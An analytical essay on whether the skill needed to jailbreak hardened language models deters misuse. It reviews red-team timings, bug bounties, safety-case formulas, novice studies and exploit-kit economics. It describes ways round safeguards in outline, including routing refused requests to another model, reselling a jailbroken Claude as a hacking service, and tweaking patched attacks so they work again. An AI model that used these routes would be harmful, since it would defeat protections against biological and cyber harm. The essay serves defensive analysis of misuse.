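# Automation and the skill barrier that protects hardened language models

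## What is the skill barrier, and whom is it meant to stop?

The skill barrier is the expertise and effort needed to get harmful help from a well-protected large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks by itself. The knowledge that lets a model help a vaccine researcher or a network administrator also lets it help someone who wants to spread a disease or break into a company's computers. Companies that sell access to models therefore add safeguards, which are measures to stop a model from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is a way of getting that help anyway. The strongest commercial models are mostly hardened, meaning that their developers have combined several layers of safeguards and had skilled attackers test them. Few people have the expertise to get past those layers or can put in the effort. Developers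 do not expect the barrier to stop everyone, but they hope it stops nearly everyone who would do harm.

### The layers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with several layers of safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down certain requests. The developer also uses separate filters called classifiers. One rejects harmful requests, and another reads each request together with the answer and blocks the answer if it looks dangerous. Both log what they catch, and the developer uses the logs to monitor accounts. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a temporary suspension, then a warning, then a ban, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder to come back under another name. The developer also pays outsiders who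 report jailbreaks, and retrains the model and its filters on known jailbreaks every 24 hours.

Ordinary users experience these layers mostly as a nuisance. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, the blogger thezvi noted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions sent users to a weaker model. He also noted that anyone who wanted to use Fable had to let the company keep their data for 30 days. Bans can be weak against a determined organisation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operator who ran a platform for life scientists in countries where the company offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days.

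### One lapse or a master key

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a test from an industry consortium, measures jailbreaks by giving a model a harmful request plainly, then in a disguised form, and checking whether the model behaves worse the second time. (A model that answers the plain request has also failed, but without a jailbreak.) The benchmark defines risk as the likelihood of a harmful outcome combined with its severity. The skill barrier reduces only the likelihood, because once someone gets past it, the harm is as severe as it would have been without any safeguards.

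A single lapse yields one answer, but a serious project needs many, including answers to problems that come up along the way. Developers therefore most fear a universal jailbreak, which works on a wide range of harmful requests to a given model. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy way to turn any question into one that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. In practice, universality is a matter of degree. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on Anthropic's filters, gave attackers eight target questions and counted an answer as a success if it earned at least half the score of an unprotected model's answer. It classed an attack that succeeded on more than five questions as a "high-risk vulnerability". The research group FAR.AI, in its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), counts how many of five critical areas of misuse each universal jailbreak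 covers.

Computer security has an older name for failures like the universal jailbreak. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and security writer, calls them class breaks, and *Class Breaks*, published on Schneier on Security, explains the term with door locks. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and an attacker has to pick each lock separately. But a design flaw in a hotel's electronic locks can let one attacker make a card that opens every door, and if the attacker publishes the software, anyone can do the same.

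### The claim, and who relies on it

The strongest form of the argument for the skill barrier is that people who might misuse a model vary widely in skill, and few are highly skilled, so each increase in the skill a jailbreak requires shuts out most of the people who could still manage one before. On this view, the barrier only has to demand more skill than people with bad intentions usually have. It doesn't have to stop the best attackers, because most of them don't want to hurt anyone.

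There is reason to think that people with dangerous skills seldom want to misuse them. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) observes that any doctor knows how to poison someone, yet murderous doctors are rare, because the long training that gives people such skills also gives them a moral code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will supply the skill without the training. He argued in an essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that unskilled bad actors "might have stood to benefit the most" from AI that makes mass killing easier. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* highlighted the essay's central figure, a "disturbed loner" whom AI raises to the level of a virologist with a doctorate. On this view, incompetence has been protecting the public. A hardened model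 restores some of that protection, because a loner who no longer needs to be a virologist still needs to be good at jailbreaking. The argument is weaker for organised groups, and Amodei concedes in the essay that many terrorists are relatively well educated.

Anthropic openly relies on this reasoning. Its biology classifier is meant to keep novices from getting information about known biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It is not designed to stop experts working on something new, and in two cases the company disclosed, it largely did not impede researchers redesigning venoms and toxins, as intended. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot be the only layer of protection, because no filter can infer an expert's intentions from technical questions that are equally useful for medicine and weapons. It wants to limit access to the most advanced biological capabilities to users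 it has vetted.

The same reasoning appears in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases based on a model's lack of dangerous capabilities from those based on safeguards. Once a model has such capabilities, only the argument from safeguards is left, and someone has to assess how good the safeguards are.

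Clymer and colleagues answer with a number. Their novice is a lone individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts as one only after more than two weeks' work. A red team, people paid to break the safeguards, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots each member's time against the requests answered. The curves then feed an estimate of expected yearly harm:

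R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the damage from a successful one, *f(t)* is the distribution of the time that novices are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after investing time *t*. Safeguards affect *p*. A novice who makes *Q* requests a day to an unprotected model needs *r/Q* days to make *r* requests. Safeguards add *E(r)*, the time spent evading them, so the novice needs *r/Q + E(r)* days to reach the same chance of success. The developer calculates *R* for a world with the safeguarded model and for a world with no model. The difference is the uplift, the extra harm that the model makes possible.

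An invented example shows how much *E(r)* matters. Suppose a project needs 60 requests and, at three a day, takes 20 days on an unprotected model. If getting each request past the filters takes an extra day, the project takes 80 days, and many people who would have spent three weeks on it will give up. If someone instead spends two days finding a universal jailbreak that works for all 60 requests, the project takes 22 days, so the safeguards barely delay it.

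The estimate assumes that red-teamers are on average more competent than novices, so a novice would need more hours than they do. That seems fair for a novice working alone. But Clymer and colleagues concede that many more people will look for vulnerabilities after release, and that people with no harmful aims may find and share universal jailbreaks, which novices can then use. They propose a fast response in which the red team keeps working after release, searches the internet for jailbreaks and buys them as a novice could, and the developer repairs or restricts the model within a month of a warning.

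They also simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit because novices still had to finish their projects, so a month's delay was short enough. I would not put much weight on the three-month figure, because it comes from example settings in what the paper calls a toy model.

The simulation also assumes that releasing the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts, though a working tool in circulation might well tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month is too slow for harms that take only days to carry out.

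### Three skills and four stages

When people talk about "the skill needed to misuse a model," they conflate three abilities: finding a jailbreak, using one someone else found, and carrying out the harm itself.

Red-team results measure how hard it is to find an attack that works. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing, found that the best-protected models now require longer and more sophisticated attacks for some kinds of malicious request. The testers still found vulnerabilities in every system they tested.

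Using a jailbreak may take almost no skill. By Clymer and colleagues' definition, a person who has a universal jailbreak can evade the safeguards without doing anything else difficult. Even if an expert needs weeks to jailbreak a model, anyone may be able to do it the day after the expert posts the result. FAR.AI's leaderboard comes with a minimum standard aimed at this weakness, under which no known or readily discoverable jailbreak from a defined set should work.

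The skill needed to carry out the harm itself depends on the field. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with a group that had only the internet. Someone still has to do the laboratory work. In computer crime, the model can also do much of the work. Anthropic reports that a hacktivist with stolen access keys and several financially motivated individuals each sustained campaigns against multiple victims that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

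These abilities need not belong to the same person. The platform whose operator Anthropic banned served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists. The scientists knew biology, and the platform's developer got around Claude's safeguards by routing requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

A jailbreak passes from expert to novice in four stages: discovery, packaging, distribution and use. Someone finds a technique that works, and that person or another turns it into a tool, script or service that works for people who do not understand it. The package then reaches novices by sale, gift or leak, and they use it. Expertise matters in discovery and usually in packaging. Distribution depends more on contacts and customers, and a good package takes very little skill to use.

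### Only the first attacker needs to be skilled

Schneier objected long before there were hardened language models that a skilled attacker can automate an attack for people without skill. In February 2000 attackers knocked prominent websites offline by flooding them with traffic from hijacked computers. The attack was complicated, Schneier (2000) wrote, but it took only "one talented programmer with a poor sense of ethics" to automate it, and after that an attacker needed only a mouse. Schneier made the point more generally in *Secrets and Lies*, published the same year. Udell (2021) lists the three advantages that the book attributes to online criminals: automation, action at a distance, and "technique propagation", the ease with which one person's discovery spreads to others. Schneier (2001) told the US Senate Subcommittee on Science, Technology, and Space that skilled attackers can "encapsulate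 their attacks in software" for people with no skill.

Schneier (2001) gave the fullest version that November, in a newsletter describing the life of a software flaw. Someone discovers the flaw, news of it spreads, someone writes a tool that exploits it, and the manufacturer issues a patch. Danger grows at each step until the patch, but Schneier wrote that it rises by orders of magnitude once the tool exists, because software can "separate skill from ability" and can be copied for free. The sequence closely resembles discovery, packaging, distribution and use, but defenders of a hosted model have an advantage because the model runs on its developer's machines, so a repair reaches every user at once. In 2001 a patch helped only the owners who installed it, and many never did.

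Schneier has since applied the argument to AI, and expects guardrails to fail in the long term. In his 2026 essay, he bases that forecast mainly on open-weight models, which are a separate way around the barrier because anyone can download and run them without a developer watching. He says they are just as good as the leading commercial models, which overstates their ability. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that they were four to eight months behind in late 2025.

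The objection about tools applies even where no such substitute exists. Schneier told the senators that a safe carries a rating, such as 60 minutes against a professional with tools and a torch, and that the rating is useful only if guards arrive within the hour. Red-team hours are a similar rating, and the month's grace in Clymer and colleagues' plan corresponds to the time the guards have to arrive. But a burglar opens only one safe, whereas someone who finds a universal jailbreak can open the model for everyone who gets a copy of the jailbreak. In the formula, *E(r)* then applies to one person, possibly a hobbyist who intends no harm, instead of to each novice. The rest pay whatever the package costs. How far that undermines the barrier depends on how quickly packages reach people who would misuse them and how long the packages work before the developer blocks them.

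## How much skill does it take to jailbreak a hardened model today?

Testers usually measure the skill barrier by how many hours experts need to break a model's safeguards. By that measure, the best-protected models have become much harder to jailbreak since 2024, though only for certain kinds of request. Nearly all the measurements come from professionals or keen volunteers, and there is far less evidence about the novices developers most want to stop.

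### Ten minutes and seven hours

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a comparison of two of its tests on leading systems released six months apart. In each test, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak that would get answers to questions about biological misuse. Finding one took 10 minutes on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

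The ratio oversimplifies the comparison because the expert did different work in each test. On the first system, the expert took ten minutes to look up a publicly known flaw and apply it. On the second, the expert had to develop a new attack, which took seven hours.

The institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it has tested. These jailbreaks reliably extract forbidden information, and the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. Xander Davies, whose team at the institute does this work, has tested systems with both OpenAI and Anthropic. In a conference talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) called attack time "a pretty rough metric" but welcomed its rise as real progress. He also said that his team had developed more sophisticated attacks each time defenders improved, and that developers were a long way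 from stopping dedicated adversaries.

### Strong protection for a few requests

The long attack times apply to a small share of possible requests. Davies described one model that took his team about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times also vary by developer. Some recent models took about 30 minutes and others about 5 hours, and the institute's version of this comparison uses the same type of request for each model. According to the summary published with the talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Anyone who has a model's files can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any filters, and the developer cannot repair copies already downloaded.

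Developers have concentrated on biology partly because the potential harm is so great. The UK AI Security Institute adds that a category with few legitimate uses is easier to block without annoying honest users. Even within a protected category, it found gaps, including malicious requests that models answered without any jailbreak. This unevenness helps explain why the public evidence seems contradictory. A company's report that experts struggled for hours with its biology safeguards can be true even if someone on social media shows the same model producing something vile that day.

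Smarter models are not reliably harder to jailbreak, even though they might be expected to recognise tricks better. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with how often a selection of attacks succeeded against them in a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. GPQA scores only weakly predicted robustness. The R² was 0.097, which means that a straight-line relationship with GPQA score accounted for just under 10% of the variation in robustness.

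Davies said that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but that the effect was tiny compared with the 40-fold rise in attack time. He conceded that GPQA is a flawed measure of capability. Even so, the finding supports his view that robustness comes mainly from the resources developers put into it, through extra training, separate filters and repairs. A very capable model may be easy to jailbreak if its developer puts little into robustness. A more capable model can even be easier to attack than its predecessor if its developer does not improve the monitoring to match.

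### Trials with prizes

Anthropic has tested its filters on much larger groups. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype filter that it trained, using a written set of rules, to recognise forbidden content. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that worked on all ten, but nobody found one. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and cost too much to run.

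In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public demonstration that challenged participants to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours in total and held more than 300,000 conversations with the model. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used a jailbreak that Anthropic considered borderline universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

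Anthropic's chart of the results shows that 339 people passed the first question. That is also the number of participants, so the count probably leaves out anyone who failed at the start. Only about one in 85 of those counted got forbidden answers to all eight questions, which supports the claim that few people have the skill to jailbreak a hardened model. Still, with a few hundred volunteers trying, someone succeeded within a week.

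Two features of the demonstration made the task easier than real misuse. An automatic grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone planning a real attack would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left its filters unchanged all week. In normal operation, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and fixed weaknesses as they appeared.

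*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports similar trials of four later configurations. In these trials, a universal jailbreak is one that got the model to answer all eight target questions, which is more serious than the high-risk flaws described earlier.

| Version of the filters | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Universal jailbreaks in the trial | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for a universal jailbreak |
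| One filter that reads request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal jailbreak |
| Cheaper two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for a high-risk flaw |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the high-risk flaw |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to jailbreak the production version. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version had the lowest rate of successful attacks of any approach the company has tested. This version is also much more practical than its predecessors, adding about 1% to computing costs and refusing 0.05% of harmless queries.

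The evidence that the newer system is harder to break is weaker than the table suggests, because high-risk flaws and universal jailbreaks are rarely found. At the previous generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four high-risk flaws and one universal jailbreak. If discoveries come at random, then even with no improvement in the filters, a trial of that size would find no universal jailbreak about a third of the time, and at most one high-risk flaw about one time in nine.

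The two-stage version gives another reason for caution about bounty results, which depend heavily on who takes part. Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts without finding a universal jailbreak. According to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find some, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Getting past the filters can also make the model less useful. When Anthropic's researchers tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its GPQA score fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. An unskilled attacker may therefore end up with a much weaker assistant. The institute's experts used jailbreaks that reduced accuracy only slightly, so skill may affect the quality of the answers as well as the chance of getting any.

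### The 2026 system cards

Developers release new models with system cards, which report on the models' abilities and safety tests. Recent cards from Anthropic give figures for computer crime, where its safeguards used to be thinner than in biology. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, SC Media reported that a public bounty had drawn about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Participants found no universal jailbreak and only two narrow ones, which worked on simpler tasks. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. The testing firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying and failing to create ransomware with an older model protected by Fable's safeguards.

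Shortly after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed that it was a real jailbreak. On 1 July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a jailbreak technique had prompted US export controls. By then Anthropic had added a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases.

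Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, describes a longer outside test. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get the model to reproduce attacks on publicly documented software flaws. The testers found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working attack from Fable 5.1 alone. Of the 11 possible breaks they reported, Anthropic judged that one was permitted use and six produced no working attack. The remaining four did produce one, but a second, less capable model supplied the decisive steps each time. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well without Fable's help.

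Two other firms had little success. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker to ask the model 200 harmful or dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

The difference between these 74 hours and the institute's seven does not show that the barrier has risen tenfold, because the tasks and the testers were different. A failed attempt also shows only that this team needed more time or a better idea. The results come from a single developer, whose next model is already out. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November.

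### What expert hours leave out

The hours experts spend finding a jailbreak don't show how much skill it takes to reuse. A universal jailbreak may take almost no skill to use, but the breaks that Trajectory Labs reported as successful were specific to their tasks and took a lot of manual work, so a novice who obtained a description of one would still have much to do. Anthropic's scheme for rating jailbreaks accounts for this difference by including how much effort a jailbreak takes to turn into an attack and how easily an attacker can obtain it, along with how much it adds to an attacker's abilities and how many tasks it works on. Anthropic rates a jailbreak "critical" only if it is serious on all four counts, and has found no evidence of one for Fable 5.1.

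The average time each person spends also doesn't reflect how much the number of people trying matters. Participants in the 2025 demonstration spent about 11 hours each, and almost all of them failed to find a universal jailbreak, but a single success is enough to produce a method that others can copy. Expert hours also don't measure the cost of a search done mostly by a machine, which may take dollars rather than days of work.

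The institute expects that a novice would take "far longer" than its expert, who needed seven hours, to develop a similar attack. That is plausible, since Davies's team had been practising for two years, but the institute does not report having timed any novices. If a novice needed ten times as long, the job would take 70 hours, or less than two weeks of full-time work. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues counts an attempt at serious harm only if someone spends more than two weeks on it, so the people it covers might well put in that much time. The barrier would stop them only if most novices could never find such an attack. A barrier that only slows people down is still useful because it gives society time to prepare, which the institute calls an "adaptation buffer".

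### How novices fare against safeguards

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI, the biosecurity group SecureBio and others, seems to contradict the institute's expectation. The researchers recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Participants worked on difficult biology problems, for up to 13 hours on the longest, with either several leading models or only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Of the participants with access, 89.6% did not indicate any difficulty getting past the safeguards. The researchers concluded that safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in realistic situations.

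The study behind the 89.6% figure shows that safeguards let a great deal of dual-use biology through, but not that novices can defeat them when a model refuses. The researchers mainly used language models to look for signs of difficulty in what participants had written, so a participant who never mentioned safeguards counted as having had no trouble with them. The tasks were benchmark questions on subjects such as virology and molecular biology, many of which a student might ask. Models refused some requests in one of the virology tasks, but participants who met no refusal did not need to jailbreak anything.

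The participants also rarely faced the kind of model that took the institute's expert seven hours to jailbreak. They used models from mid-2025, and only 11% used Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released halfway through the study under stricter safety rules than its earlier models. Not all of the participants were new to jailbreaking, either. Zhang and colleagues selected people who were inexperienced in biology, but some had worked on evaluating language models, and the group included expert red-teamers.

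The study is therefore compatible with the institute's expectation. Inventing a universal jailbreak for a hardened model may be far beyond most novices, but much of what they want to know falls outside the safeguards.

Useful answers from a language model may not help a novice much in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. Of those with access to language models, 5.2% completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The trial measured how much the models helped novices and did not test the models' safeguards.

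A direct test of the skill barrier would give people with no jailbreaking experience a hardened model and requests that it normally refuses. Some would have to find their own jailbreak, and others would receive one that an expert had already found. None of these studies made that comparison, so the 40-fold rise in expert time measures only the difficulty of finding a new jailbreak.

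## How can one expert's work give access to many unskilled users?

Someone has to discover a jailbreak only once, however many people later use it, but each new user must spend time or money to use the packaged version. Developers' tests mostly measure the time and money needed for discovery. A novice's chances depend more on how much the package takes to use, and on getting hold of one while it still works.

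The UK AI Security Institute's expert took seven hours to find a jailbreak, about 40 times as long as the ten minutes needed for the weaker system the institute tested. If 42 people share that jailbreak, the expert's time averages ten minutes per user, which cancels out the increase in difficulty. With a thousand users, it averages 25 seconds. Turning the jailbreak into a tool takes further work, but the person who packages it also does that only once.

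FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* estimates the fixed cost in dollars, as the amount an attacker would expect to spend before finding a jailbreak that works on a large share of the requests in one field (at least 75% in FAR.AI's own tests). According to FAR.AI, finding a jailbreak that works once is easy, but proving that it works reliably is expensive. People who buy a packaged jailbreak don't have to repeat that testing.

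### The arithmetic of packaging

Suppose that *P* would-be misusers could at least run a tool, and that *S* of them could jailbreak the model themselves. A tool reaches a share *r* of the people who lack the skill, and it works for a share *t* of the time. The number with access at a given moment is then

A = S + (P − S) × r × t

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula. *P* is 4,000, and hardening the model cuts *S* from 1,000 to 100.

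| Packaging | Access before hardening | Access after hardening | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |
| r = 0.2, t = 0.1 | 1,060 | 178 | 83% |
| r = 0.2, t = 0.5 | 1,300 | 490 | 62% |
| r = 1, t = 1 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 0% |

If r = 0.2 and t = 0.1, the tool reaches a fifth of the people who lack the skill and works a tenth of the time. Before hardening, 3,000 people lack the skill. The tool reaches 600 of them and, on average, adds 60 people to the 1,000 experts. After hardening, 3,900 people lack the skill, and the tool adds an average of 78 to the remaining 100 experts.

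Hardening also shifts the developer's priority from shutting out experts to shortening the time the tool works. With r = 0.2 and t = 0.5, tool users make up 390 of the 490 people who still have access. Shutting out another 90 of the 100 remaining experts would reduce the total only to 409, while halving the time the tool works would reduce it to 295.

The last row of the table corresponds to the worst case that Clymer and colleagues simulated, in which a universal jailbreak reaches every novice at once and never stops working.

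However, serious misuse takes time, and the formula measures access only at a single moment. Anthropic expects that the people its strictest safeguards target would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. A tool that works one day in ten may be nearly useless to them. In Clymer and colleagues' safety case, a hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards daily, and its experts judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day, so a jailbreak that lasted one day would yield about three useful answers.

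For harm that takes an afternoon, the formula overstates the benefit of hardening, because a misuser can wait until the tool works. If the tool reaches 20% of the unskilled and works at some point in the year, hardening cuts the number of people who have access at some time that year from 1,600 to 880, a fall of only 45%, even if *t* is small.

### Hardening can also starve the toolmakers

The table holds *r* and *t* constant while the model gets harder to jailbreak. Defenders of hardening can best reply that *t* should fall too, because experts will find fewer jailbreaks and developers will block them sooner. Suppose six tools appear each year before hardening, one after another, and each lasts a month, so that *t* is 0.5. If hardening cuts this to three tools that last 12 days each, *t* drops to about 0.1. With *r* still at 0.2, access falls from 1,300 to 178, or 86%, which is almost as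 good as having no packaging.

Hardening reduces the chance of a new tool being released more where skilled people rarely shared tools to begin with. Suppose it cuts the number of people skilled enough to build a working tool, misusers and hobbyists alike, from 1,000 to 100. If each has a 1% chance of releasing one in a given month, the chance that at least one person does so falls from almost certain to 63%. If each has only a 0.1% chance, it falls from 63% to just under 10%.

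Patches can work well against a specific attack, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did. But a post on ICLR Blogposts, a site linked to a machine-learning conference, points out that patches don't fix the underlying weakness, so a small change to a blocked attack may make it work again. A toolmaker who keeps making such changes can keep supplying unskilled customers with working attacks.

Hardening might also raise *r*. In the example, 900 people lose the ability to jailbreak the model themselves, and some of them will look for a tool, which gives sellers more reason to offer one. If *r* doubled to 0.4 while *t* stayed at 0.5, access would fall by only 32%, from 1,300 to 880.

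### Herley on attacks that scale

Nearly two billion people were online in 2010, and many neglected basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to become victims each year. To explain this, Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley's paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* distinguished scalable attacks, which take almost the same effort however many people they hit, from targeted attacks, which take additional effort for each victim. A targeted attacker reaches far fewer people and has to concentrate on those with much more to lose than most.

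Herley's *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, which Microsoft posted online in 2016, distinguishes targeted attacks from scalable ones. The cost of a targeted attack is proportional to the number of people attacked, while a scalable attack on twice as many people costs much less than twice as much. With a scalable attack, Herley told Threatpost in *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, "you attack everyone as often as possible."

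Many clever attacks never become common because they don't scale. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), which Herley wrote with Dinei Florêncio, gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This might occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but learning a million dogs' names would cost far more than the information is worth.

Jailbreaking a model by hand resembles a targeted attack, since each user has to put in effort, often for each request. A packaged universal jailbreak is scalable because many unskilled users can reuse one expert's work. The laborious, task-specific jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5.1 were closer to targeted attacks.

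Herley's analysis suggests that a safeguard can be valuable even if experts keep beating it, as long as each success takes fresh effort. One of Herley's examples is address space layout randomisation, which shuffles where a program's parts sit in a computer's memory, so an attack that works on one machine may fail on the next. If each jailbreak of a model worked for only one task or one user, packagers would have very little to sell. Whether a jailbreak works for other people and requests may therefore matter more than how long it took to find.

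That protection weakens if machines can supply the fresh effort. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) values an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and building the attack. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models will let criminals tailor attacks to each victim without paying for human labour. In one test, a model searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron and found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms. Searching the whole collection cost roughly $60 to $100 with the cheapest model services, against $1.50 with the conventional tool, but they expected the price to keep falling. If searching for jailbreaks becomes cheap in the same way, software could find a new one for each customer, and models would no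 longer be protected by the fact that a jailbreak works for only one task.

### Why a finder might keep quiet

Herley also points out that a scalable attack that reaches millions of people is hard to miss, and alerts both defenders and rival attackers. This problem is acute for anyone who sells a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the developer can see the requests and cut off every customer with one repair.

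Suppose the daily chance that the developer notices a jailbreak is proportional to the number of people using it. Doubling the users then halves the expected working life, so r × t stays the same. A tool that reaches 20% of the unskilled and works half the time gives the same average access as one that reaches all of them and works a tenth of the time. A seller who charges by the day would gain nothing in total by finding more customers, but one who takes payment up front would do better to sell to as many people as possible before the jailbreak stops working.

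Developers can make selling jailbreaks riskier by posing as customers, as the developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case does. A developer needs only one copy of a jailbreak to work out a fix, so any sale to a stranger could end the seller's business. For researchers who mean no harm, the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends withholding reusable templates and automation code from the public, while letting authorised auditors see them under controlled conditions.

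Even so, many people can benefit from a jailbreak that stays secret, because a seller can run it as a service and show customers only the answers. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, July 2026) reported that one actor had built a commercial hacking tool on jailbroken Claude models. The model's developer can still detect traffic from such a service, but it won't necessarily learn how the jailbreak works by buying a subscription.

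Herley's reasoning also applies only to people who want to make money. The 2025 survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* found that many people jailbreak chatbots to explore boundaries, entertain themselves or get information the chatbot refuses to give. Someone who posts a jailbreak to show off has no income to protect, and might be pleased if the developer has to respond.

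### Why a buyer might stay away

Buyers also have reasons to be cautious. In *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, Herley and Florêncio (2009) examined the online chat channels where criminals advertised stolen card numbers and fraud software. They argued that these channels were a "market for lemons," the economist George Akerlof's term for a market that fails because only the sellers know which goods are bad.

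In the paper's version of Akerlof's model, the quality of goods is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A seller will accept any price above *q* for an item of quality *q*, and a buyer who could verify the quality would pay up to 1.5*q*, so both sides could gain from trading any item. But buyers can't verify the quality, and at any price *p* only items of quality *p* or lower are for sale. Their average quality is *p*/2, so a buyer will pay at most 0.75*p*. That is always less than the price, so nobody trades.

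Herley and Florêncio conclude that cheats impose a tax on every deal with a stranger. Organised criminals avoid it by dealing repeatedly with partners they trust, while newcomers without skills or connections have to deal with the cheats. Some of the kits on sale secretly sent whatever the buyer stole back to the kit's author. If jailbreak markets work similarly, *r* will be lowest for isolated novices, whom hardening is mainly meant to stop.

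The comparison has limits. A buyer can't check a stolen account's balance before paying, but can test a jailbreak service with a single question if the seller allows a trial. Judging the answer is harder, because some jailbreaks make a model much less accurate and a novice may not notice that its instructions are wrong. The lemons problem also disappears when people give jailbreaks away, since nobody has to pay to find out whether they work.

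### What has a number and what does not

Researchers have measured the fixed cost of discovery far better than any term in the formula. Davies and the UK AI Security Institute have timed experts, and FAR.AI has estimated dollar costs for several models and fields. These figures don't give a value for *S*. Anthropic's 2025 demonstration suggests the skill is rare, but its participants were volunteers competing for prizes, so the share of skilled people among would-be misusers could be higher or lower.

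*P* is even harder to estimate, because people who intend serious harm are harder to count in a survey than jailbreakers are. In the 2025 survey, 168 men and 60 women had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, about a quarter of the chatbot users in the sample. Most of their stated motives were fairly harmless, so the figure is little help in estimating *P*.

Evidence on *r* and *t* is limited to scattered cases. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic has been working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common rating system for jailbreaks. Such ratings could show which jailbreaks are easiest to package, but not how many people a package reaches. Developers are in a better position to measure *t*, since their logs can show when a known jailbreak first appeared and when a repair stopped it. Estimating *r* would require customer information that sellers have strong reasons to hide.

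## What happened when exploit kits packaged skill in cybercrime?

An exploit kit is rented software that attacks visitors' browsers automatically, so the renter doesn't need to know about the flaws it uses. Criminals were selling kits by 2006, and the trade flourished for about a decade before it shrank. The trade is a useful precedent for packaged jailbreaks because it left a lot of evidence on hacked websites, in forum adverts and in antivirus records. Researchers have used that evidence to work out what a kit cost, who could get one and how long its attacks kept working.

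### From Blackhole to Angler

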